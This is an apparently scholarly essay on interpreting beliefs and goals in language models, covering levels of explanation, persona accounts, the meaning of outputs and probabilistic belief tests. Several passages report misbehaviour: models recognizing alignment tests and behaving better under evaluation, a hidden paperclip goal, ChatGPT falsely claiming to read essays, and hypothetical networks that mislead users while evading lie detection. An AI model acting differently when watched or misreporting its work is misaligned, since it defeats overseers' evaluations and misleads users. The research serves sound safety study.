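The state that plays the role of Claude's belief might be a single neuron, a group of components working together, or something that appears only in what the whole model does, so anyone looking for it has to decide where to look. Cognitive scientists and biologists have had the same problem with brains and animals, and people who study language models have borrowed their schemes for sorting explanations into levels. Two of these schemes use "level" to mean quite different things.

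### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes the physical thing that carries out those steps. The name "computational level" is confusing because that level concerns the system's task, so "task level" is clearer.

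David Marr's example was a supermarket cash register, which adds prices because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such expectation, that the order of the items shouldn't affect the total. Multiplying the prices would also meet this expectation, but then a single free item would make the whole bill zero.

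At the algorithmic level, the register might use decimal, binary or Roman numerals. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the decimal procedure: add the rightmost digits first and carry. For 89 + 12, add 9 + 2 = 11, write 1 and carry 1, then add 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 to get 101. At the implementation level, gears or transistors could carry out these steps. Each level realizes the one above it, but none can be inferred from another. For example, you can't tell whether the register works in binary from a correct total or from the fact that it contains silicon.

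### Levels made of parts

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver defines levels by dividing a system into its working parts, whereas Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same whole system, such as the cash register. When a mouse learns its way around a maze, its hippocampus forms a map of the maze, synapses in the hippocampus grow stronger, and receptor molecules at the synapses open. Each of these is a working part of the one before.

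Craver counts something as a working part if changing it changes what the whole does, and if setting the whole to work changes what the part does. The register's casing fails this test. His levels also apply only within a single mechanism, so it makes no sense to ask whether a synapse is on the same level as a gear.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) apply this kind of explanation to neural networks. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers hadn't predicted this from ordinary testing, but they could explain it once they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook stress that such parts belong to the structure a network learns. Its programmers choose the architecture and the loss beforehand,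 but they can't tell from either what the learned parts will be.

The two schemes classify the usual components of a language model differently, and writers who use Marr's scheme also disagree with one another. The main disagreement with Ku and colleagues comes from Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

| Ingredient | On Marr's scheme | On Craver's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Implementation | The layout of the parts before training |
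| Weights | Implementation | The strengths of connections between the smallest parts |
| Circuits | Implementation for Ku and colleagues, evidence about the algorithm for Kelly | A middle level, if they help produce the behaviour in question |
| Training loss | Task, though Kelly denies that it describes the trained system | On no level, because it isn't a part of the model |
| Persona | Task, if the task is to write what a certain character would say | Behaviour of the whole, unless some part inside produces it |

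A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out an identifiable step. The best-known example involves induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Abernathy", an induction head helps the model continue the next "Mrs" with "Abernathy". The disagreement about the loss is more substantive than the one about circuits, which is mostly about wording. The same circuit can be described by its algorithm ("find the last occurrence and copy what followed") or by its implementation ("these two heads in these two layers do it").

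### The training loss as history

Ku and colleagues put next-token prediction at the task level because people wrote the training objective themselves and so understand it better than anything else about the model. From this description, they predict that a system trained this way should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency is irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, probably because people write "30" more often.

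Kelly accepts such results but thinks people conclude too much from them. Calling a language model a next-token predictor or a pattern matcher is like calling a river "just gravity acting on water". Gravity shapes the river, but naming it doesn't explain why the river has these tributaries. The training objective similarly shapes the model, but many internal organizations could satisfy it.

The term "next-token predictor" combines two claims, that the network outputs a probability for each possible next token and that past training adjusted its weights to lower the loss on a body of text. Nothing computes that loss while Claude is answering a user. The distinction hardly matters for the cash register, because its makers wanted a machine that adds and that is what it does. Claude's developers trained it for other things after pre-training, so the pre-training objective is a poor guide to how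 it now responds to a request about bleach.

Biologists distinguish between proximate and ultimate causes. In "Cause and Effect in Biology" (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were that the days had grown short enough and a cold front had come through. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects, those that stayed for the winter starved, and the survivors passed on a disposition to leave. Both explanations are true, and the second doesn't require the bird to know anything about starvation. By this distinction, the loss is part of the ultimate explanation of Claude's refusal, and the activations at the first token are part of the proximate one.

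Ku and colleagues compare training to evolutionary pressure, so they disagree with Kelly partly about whether Marr's "why" can be a question about the past. For chat models, it seems better to define the task level without reference to the past, because later training can change the task without erasing habits from earlier training.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect. Natural selection acts on populations over generations, while training changes one network in small steps, more like an upbringing. The zoologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions, which He and colleagues also recommend to AI researchers, are how a trait works, how it develops in the individual, what it is good for and how it evolved. Training is at least as relevant to the question about development as to the one about evolution. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes a "learning mechanics"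 that would, among other things, explain how internal mechanisms such as induction heads form during training.

### One ability, several explanations

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, classifies explanations by the level of organization they address, the mode of analysis behind them, the stretch of time they cover and how widely they generalize. It applies this scheme to research on in-context learning and on grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples.

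In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the prompt "table → table, bread → pain, dog →", a capable model will continue with "chien", the French for dog, although the word "French" doesn't appear in the prompt.

One explanation treats the model as if it were weighing hypotheses. Its training text came from many sources with different regularities, so a good predictor has to work out which kind of text it is reading. Suppose that "copy the word" and "translate into French" start out equally likely. The first example fits both equally well. Suppose the second has a probability of 0.9 under translation and 0.001 under copying. Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

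$$\frac{P(\text{French}\mid\text{examples})}{P(\text{copy}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.9}\times\frac{0.9}{0.001}=900$$

Another explanation involves induction heads. Kelly cites the finding that they form in a sharp transition early in training, just as the model's in-context learning abruptly improves. The timing is suggestive, but a head that only copied would look back from the last arrow and produce "table" or "pain". To produce "chien", the network needs something that matches the relation between the words, not just the tokens.

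The Bayesian and induction-head explanations differ in organization, since the first describes the whole model and the second describes parts of it. They also differ in mode of analysis, because the Bayesian explanation comes from working out what an ideal predictor would do and the induction-head explanation comes from inspecting and disabling components. They have the same temporal scope, what happens while the model reads one prompt, but an account of the sharp transition has to cover a stretch of training. The Bayesian explanation should generalize to any good predictor of such text, but a circuit found in one transformer might be absent from the next.

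So someone who says "it isn't Bayesian inference, it's induction heads" may be contrasting two correct answers. The two answers can still conflict. If the heads in some network couldn't produce anything close to the 900-to-1 preference, the Bayesian account would be wrong about that network.

### Whether prompting has a level of its own

People discovered in-context learning by prompting language models, not by examining their internals. Holtzman and Tan describe it as a side effect of scaling, and they argue that prompting is a behavioural science with its own proper level of abstraction. They write that if we met an intelligent alien species, we would learn things from playing cards with its members that dissection would be unlikely to show. By their account, interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses that people already had.

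*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) gives a reason to start with behaviour. The image generator DALL·E 2, for example, seemed to have a hidden vocabulary of invented words that reliably produced certain kinds of picture. Until researchers know which words trigger this behaviour and how far it extends, they have no good way to decide which neurons to examine.

He et al. also see a role for behavioural experiments, mainly at Marr's task level, and insist that no level is enough by itself. They use deception as an example. At the task level, researchers ask what would count as lying for an AI system and what determines when it lies. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they ask which layers and attention heads are involved. He et al. found in 2024 that most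 research addressed the implementation level and that the task level was relatively neglected. This is awkward because searching for the circuit that produces lies presupposes some view of what a lie is.

Prompting looks more like a method than a level, because the same prompts can provide evidence at more than one of Marr's levels. Holtzman and Tan recount that GPT-4 could decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places but had trouble encoding text in it. This result describes what the model can do, and it is also evidence that the model's algorithm is not a simple letter-shifting rule, which would work equally well in both directions.

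They also claim that language models, unlike people, don't suffer from observer effects, but this is no longer tenable. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%, which showed that the behavioural evidence alone had been misleading.

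### Where the laboratories look

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* opens with this case. In that December 2025 paper, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a measurable task connected to a safety goal and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probing and steering. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but it couldn't tell how useful a given level of accuracy was. Its prediction that probes built from the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data was mostly wrong.

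DeepMind's change is partly a change of level, since a steering vector is much coarser than a circuit. Subtracting the vector can show that a direction matters, but not how later layers use it. The larger change is in what the team counts as success. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team replied, in effect, that it isn't asking everyone to stop pursuing the grand goals, which it calls far out of reach but doesn't rule out.

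Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which can't be read directly from a list of components.

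*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example of explanation at a higher level. One copy of a language model describes an activation in ordinary words, another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description, and researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. The description interprets an internal state without breaking it into parts. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions pointed to cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

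While other researchers move to higher-level explanations, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues for going back to single neurons, which many had given up on because each seemed to respond to a mix of things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he contends that those researchers misread the classic evidence, and that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarizes a related Goodfire result: pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If this holds up, the lowest level is far more accessible than DeepMind's team assumed, though getting from a dictionary of neurons to an account of what Claude believed would still take further work.

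### Answers from the wrong level

Saying that Claude's developers trained it to predict the next token does not explain why it refused to write the bleach advertisement because, like "matrix multiplication", that description would fit just as well if Claude had written it. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. A description that is equally true of accurate and ludicrous diagnoses does not help the doctor decide.

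We can catch this mistake by asking the question as a contrast, such as why Claude refused rather than complied. A good answer cites something that would have been different if Claude had complied. Facts about training can pass this test. For example, the fact that 30 appears more often than 29 in GPT-4's training text can explain why it counted to 30 better than to 29. The fact that GPT-4 was trained on text can't explain the difference, because it applies equally to both numbers.

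People also make the opposite mistake. Saying that a "harmful request" feature was active doesn't explain how Claude came to refuse such requests, because the feature is part of what needs explaining. In Mayr's terms, it gives a proximate answer to a question about the ultimate cause.

A subtler version of this mistake is to treat a fact about part of a model as a fact about the whole model. Queloz and Beckmann argue that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output of a language model, reinforcing or outweighing one another. A model could therefore run a sound procedure for diagnosing a disease and still give the wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a feature that researchers have labelled "deception" might be active because the model is lying or because it has detected that the user is lying.

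## Deciding whether the text, the character or the network is interpreted

Suppose Claude refuses to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia, then writes a short story in which a janitor called Ray scrubs a bathroom with it and declares it perfectly safe. Whether "it believes the mixture is safe" is true depends on what "it" refers to. The claim is true of Ray. It is probably false of the Assistant, the persona that developers train a chat model to write as, since the Assistant refused to advertise the mixture. The story contains a sentence saying that the mixture is safe, but a text can't hold beliefs. The network produced both Ray's line and the refusal, and it may have no belief about the mixture.

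Two people who disagree about whether "Claude" knows that the mixture is toxic may therefore be talking about different things, in which case no experiment will settle their disagreement. Similarly, a probe meant to detect the model's beliefs may instead detect a character's. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a finding that a direction encoding whether a claim is true depends on the persona a model has adopted.

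### Reading the text

The option that assumes the least is to interpret the text without making claims about minds. Scholars of literature and law have long done this through hermeneutics, the study of how to interpret texts and judge interpretations. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) apply hermeneutics to generative AI in *Computational hermeneutics*. They stress that a text has meaning only in context and that several readings can be valid at once, even when they conflict.

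A chemistry teacher might read Claude's refusal as a useful warning, while a professional cleaner might find it condescending. Both can defend their readings by pointing to the wording, the request and the conventions of polite English, without supposing that anything felt concern or contempt.

Some readings are still better than others. A reader uses the parts of a text to understand the whole, then uses the whole to reinterpret the parts, a process scholars call the hermeneutic circle. If Ray's story ends in an ambulance, his earlier confidence becomes ironic, and anyone who still reads the story as endorsing the mixture is wrong.

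Kommers and colleagues also think that AI systems themselves "do" interpretation, though they warn against attributing human intentions to them. They see the hermeneutic circle at work in the attention layers, which relate each token to the rest of the sequence. The comparison is loose because, in models that write one token at a time, attention draws only on earlier positions. The activations at Ray's boast therefore don't change when the ambulance arrives, although later positions can take both into account.

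Interpreting the text is enough to judge whether an answer is rude or misleading. It helps little in predicting what the same model will write later, which is the main reason to interpret the character or the network as well.

### Whether the outputs mean anything

Even a reading of the text assumes that it has a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny this. Their argument goes as follows:

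1. What a sentence says on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions.
2. This is true of all expressions, not just obviously ambiguous ones.
3. Language models don't have the necessary intentions.
4. Therefore their outputs say nothing.

For the first step, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what the object is. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, although her listeners' reading of "bat" would make her sentence true. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant.

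The second step depends on the fact that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own. The same string could belong to any number of possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. For this to work, it is enough that Sita's concept of the animal, rather than of the sports equipment, led her to say the word. She doesn't have to think about conventions.

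They give several reasons for the third step. Programs split text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to meaning. The token for "bat" gets the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the club. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Random sampling can produce contradictory answers to the same question, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of expressing one belief. They say outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can learn true things from it.

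The point about vectors is true only of the network's first step, because attention layers then add context, such as whether the sentence is about caves or cricket. There is also evidence of something like intentions. Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the words towards that ending. But a plan to use a word is less than an intention to tell somebody something.

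The best reply is that language can be meaningful without communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, while accepting that chatbots probably lack such intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor wants Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, to get her medication at 6 p.m. He checks his watch, points at the room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped at four, an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions because the doctor's words had a public meaning that he didn't intend.

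A similar point applies to slips of the tongue involving single words. Someone who says "tennis bat" while meaning to say "tennis racket" has still said "bat". Stone and Stojnić think the word is determined by the item that the speaker's language system selected and the history connecting that item to the word's first use. They find a counterpart in language models, where training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when the nearby words are about tennis, which separates the word for sports equipment from the word for noise.

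The doctor did intend to communicate something in English, so his case shows that meaning can differ from intention but not that it can exist without intention. The account of words has to support that second claim, and it also answers a thought experiment by Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts were otherwise the same, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so nothing in the network would determine what its outputs mean. Stone and Stojnić can reply that the words would have different histories. But then even a complete mechanistic description of the network would not be enough to determine what its outputs mean, unless it also covered where the training text came from.

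Stone and Stojnić also have a practical argument that ChatGPT's sentences have meaning. In 2025 ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, and quoted lines she had never written. Her complaint that this was false makes sense only if the sentences had meaning. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether ChatGPT itself *meant* anything by them.

### The Assistant as a character

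The idea that language models work by modelling characters goes back at least to 2022, when Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus each proposed a version of it. As Beckmann and Butlin summarize janus's account, a pre-trained model is a simulator that can generate a vast range of characters without being any of them. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots in terms of role play. These accounts made the characters look too numerous and short-lived to have beliefs of their own. That description fits pre-trained models better than chat models, whose developers work hard to give one character stable traits.

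Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave this idea a name and a more definite form. They published it on Anthropic's alignment blog in February and claimed no originality for it. Their model makes four claims:

- Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, which draws on real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
- Post-training shifts this distribution. Each example makes characters who would respond that way more likely, and other characters less likely.
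- The result is still a distribution, so the conversation also affects which version of the Assistant appears.
- The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of what the chat model does, so anyone predicting its behaviour should ask what the Assistant would do.

Marks and colleagues allow that the Assistant may not explain everything a model does. Post-training teaches new skills, such as Anthropic's format for calling software tools, that no persona from pre-training had. The Assistant's character can also vary, since a prompt full of examples of compliance can produce an Assistant that complies with harmful requests. The network can stop portraying the Assistant altogether. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued it as computer code. Marks and colleagues attribute some mistakes that no human would make to the network portraying the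 Assistant badly.

Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and it supplied the goal of making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal.

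Much of the evidence is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", which Marks and colleagues attribute to the human characters in its training text. They could have explained "your ancestors" just as well by attributing it to an AI character. They admit that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their model. Pangolin is better evidence because the description specified in advance what the character would do.

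Another reason to treat the Assistant as a subject is that a chat model's "I" seems to usually refer to it. Language models can recognize their own writing with high accuracy from a sentence or two. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had models play various personas and tested which texts each persona would claim as its own. It concludes that this self-recognition is recognition of the Assistant.

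The Assistant's goals matter outside the story even if it is a character, because its lines can run software and send emails. Claims about it are therefore not just true in a story, the way it is true in a play that Hamlet is a prince. Marks and colleagues also say that to write the Assistant's lines, the network has to maintain a model of the Assistant's beliefs, goals and preferences, and that this model determines what the Assistant would do. An interpretive claim about the Assistant is then partly a claim about the network's internal states, which researchers can look for in the activations.

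### Agency outside the character

"The network" is also ambiguous. It could mean the weights, a particular piece of hardware, or the model as it runs in one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think the weights and the hardware are poor candidates for a mind, because the same weights behave very differently in different conversations, and one conversation may move between servers that each handle many others. If a chat service switched models partway through the line about the rabbit, after "His hunger", the new model would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". The text and perhaps the character would continue, but a different network would be producing them. For this reason Beckmann and Butlin prefer the model as it runs in one conversation, though they think a persona, either within a conversation or across many, is also a serious candidate.

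Any of these networks might have goals that the Assistant lacks. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this, using "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them.

| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth, named after a monster from horror fiction | A network with its own, possibly alien, goals, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | In unfamiliar situations, behaviour may stop fitting any character |
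| Actor | Another humanlike persona that plays the Assistant | No difference if the actor is faithful; otherwise, lines that serve the actor's goals |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between personas | Each passage fits some persona, but the switches serve a goal that none of them has |
| Author | A simulated author or story in which the Assistant appears | The Assistant may change as the plot requires, without planning to |
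| Operating system | A simulation with no goals of its own | Knowing the Assistant is enough, apart from errors and simple filters |

On the router view, lie detection might miss some cases in which a network misleads its user. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to portray an Alice who lies. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say that he doesn't know. Both responses mislead the user, but a probe for a lying character might not detect the second.

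*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes four features that bear on the actor view. When researchers strengthened them, the model spoke as the Assistant, commenting on how it would play another role instead of playing it. This suggests that the Assistant can be the actor behind other characters, but it doesn't show that anyone is acting the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues give a general reason to expect little agency outside personas. Pre-training has already taught the network to simulate many kinds of agents, and adapting one of them is probably easier than learning a new kind of agency from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But other kinds of agency are possible, since networks have learned to play chess and Go from random weights, with no human character to copy. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could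 allow such agency to develop, though they saw no sign in 2025 that their persona-based account was becoming less accurate.

Chat models mostly behave like text predictors outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. Marks and colleagues count this against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because a network with its own goals might be expected to pursue them outside the chat format too. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time they gave it the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text.

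### The coin-flip test

Their most interesting exception is an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message. In the message, the user offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. If the coin lands heads, the Assistant is to calculate the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, to write a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result of the flip.

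Anthropic had already found that the dice problem was among Claude's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program among its least preferred. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, which leaves 11% for other continuations. Counting only heads and tails, the preferred outcome had a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.01), or about 99%.

Marks and colleagues repeated the test with all 25 pairings of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks. They tested each pair with heads assigned first to one task and then to the other, which made 50 variants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially more probability to the preferred outcome across these variants, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

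Swapping heads and tails rules out a simple bias toward the word "heads", and the base model's results indicate that post-training caused the effect. Post-training therefore changed more than what the Assistant says. This is evidence against the strictest operating-system view, on which a chat model is still purely a predictor, because a good predictor should not predict that a fair coin will favour the Assistant.

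The test doesn't show whose preference it is. On the shoggoth view, the network has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. On the author view, it has learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. A looser operating-system view explains the result as leakage, in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes, including the user's lines.

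A small result from Beckmann and Butlin complicates the leakage explanation. In one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, they held the persona near the Assistant while the model wrote its replies. This hardly changed the model's activations while it read the user's messages, so they suggest that the Assistant persona is active only during replies. If that were true of Claude, the Assistant's traits would have to reach the user's lines some other way. But the result may not carry over, because Qwen was reading the user's messages, while Claude was writing one.

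The bias could also arise without any preference between tasks. In the published example, the dispreferred task is a request to help poison a city, and post-training may have made the network less likely to write anything that leads to it, as with the anthrax list. Researchers could check this by pairing two harmless tasks, one that Claude likes and one that it finds tedious. They could also have the coin decide what a human colleague must do. If the bias remained with harmless tasks but disappeared when the coin decided a colleague's task, it would look more like a preference about the Assistant's own work than a tendency to write happy endings.

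## Testing whether beliefs and goals predict behaviour

Claude's bias in the coin-flip test looks like a preference because a preference would explain it. Interpretationists treat this kind of evidence as decisive. According to Lederman and Mahowald's statement of the view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 version, which Smolin and Wilder quote, requires sufficiently good prediction. It applies to particular beliefs and desires, so a model could meet the standard for one belief but not another.

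Lederman and Mahowald use "well" to mean roughly that the explanation is simple enough for how accurately it predicts, over a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. By this standard, apples don't have desires. A desire to reach the ground would explain an apple's fall about as simply as gravity does, but it predicts badly in other situations, since an apple with that desire should roll itself off the table. People do have desires, because although cell biology might predict someone's purchase of a coffee a little better than a desire for coffee does, the gain in accuracy wouldn't justify the enormous loss of simplicity.

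Their example for language models is a prompt stating that someone called Lu is a professor of French history. The model then writes that Lu holds office hours and reads French. An explanation from the weights would be correct but impossible to follow, whereas "it believes that Lu is a French history professor" is short and predicts most of the answers. Attributing beliefs can also help predict a model's mistakes. If the model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, the attributed belief predicts that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it put the office in Chicago and then in Rome, the attribution would no longer explain anything. Neither definition specifies how much inconsistency rules out a belief.

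### A bet as a test

Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.8 for some event, and a researcher offers it a ticket that pays 100 points if the event occurs. The ticket costs 70. The expected gain is

$$0.8\times100-70=10$$

so a model that believes its own report and wants points should buy. At a price of 85 it should refuse, because it would lose 5 points on average. The switch should come at 80.

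To check this, the researcher offers the ticket at many prices, each in a fresh conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answers. If the model switches from buying to refusing near 80, its choices agree with its report. If it buys at 70 and refuses at 60, no belief combined with a desire for points can explain its choices. A switch at 55 is harder to interpret, because the model might be less confident than it reported or might dislike risk.

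Testing whether a model acts on its beliefs doesn't require knowing whether the event occurs. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time, but a calibrated model can still make bets that its own probabilities don't justify. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Pal and colleagues that well-calibrated reports don't necessarily lead to consistent actions. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) compared models' stated beliefs with their moves in a chess variant with hidden information, and found that they don't always match at the moment of the move.

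The attribution also has to beat predictions that don't mention belief. If the model buys 70 of 100 tickets, always guessing "buy" is right 70 times, so an attribution that is right 72 times adds almost nothing. The rule "it buys any ticket priced under 75" is harder to beat, and the attribution can do so only by predicting which events the model will bet on at the same price. A statistical fit to the model's past choices is the hardest to beat, but the attribution should have the advantage of also predicting kinds of choice that the fit has never covered.

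### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder built such a test. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

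The model received 16 separate prompts for each case, three about how likely the event was and 13 requiring a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In the first prompt of one set, the model was told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In the second, it was told that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and otherwise loses 1. Anyone who maximizes expected value should answer all three the same way.

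They then assumed that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. This assumption needs restrictions, because one number could encode any behaviour at all if its first digit stood for the first answer, its second digit for the second, and so on. They imposed two. Once $z$ is known, one answer must give no further information about another. And a higher $z$ must make a "yes" more likely, according to

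$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}_j\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and each decision prompt $j$ has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$. With invented values $\alpha=5.55$ and $\beta=4$, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no at a belief of 20%. It says yes about 90% of the time at a belief of 30%, and about 4% of the time at 10%. Decision theory supplies a further condition, that $z$ should contain everything about the true state that the model used in deciding. Smolin and Wilder checked this afterwards and found only small violations in highly capable models, below 5% in relative terms.

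For cases outside the fitted data, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order; guessing would score 0.5. Scores were between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. One hidden number was enough, since adding a second or allowing more complicated curves hardly helped.

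They also left one kind of decision, or one field, out of the fit and then predicted the decisions in it. These predictions stayed highly accurate for the best models. This result is the strongest evidence against the rival account without beliefs, because a predictor that had only learned which patients a model screens could not predict which werewolf bets it takes.

In the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. That is a good reason to take these models' stated probabilities seriously. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

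The beliefs also depended on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

A hospital's risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would pass much of this test, because it computes one number per patient and bases its recommendations on that number. An interpretationist can say that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief, much as the computer scientist John McCarthy said of thermostats in 1979. The language models' results are more impressive because the same description worked across three unrelated fields and differently worded prompts. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

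### The same answer, held more or less firmly

Their test used single decisions, and a belief should also predict what happens when new evidence arrives. Suppose that one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no idea of the coin's bias, the probability each should give to heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

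which is 0.5 for both. After one more head, the first person should move to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51. A bet on that toss alone would not have told them apart.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's content, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They measured weight by adding $m$ new tosses and estimating how strongly the final answer still followed the old proportion of heads ($a$) and how strongly it followed the new one ($S$):

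$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, an ideal reasoner has $a=64/82$ and $S=16/82$, so $w=16\times4=64$. These values are the same whether the reasoner saw the 64 tosses listed in order or only read the number of heads and tails.

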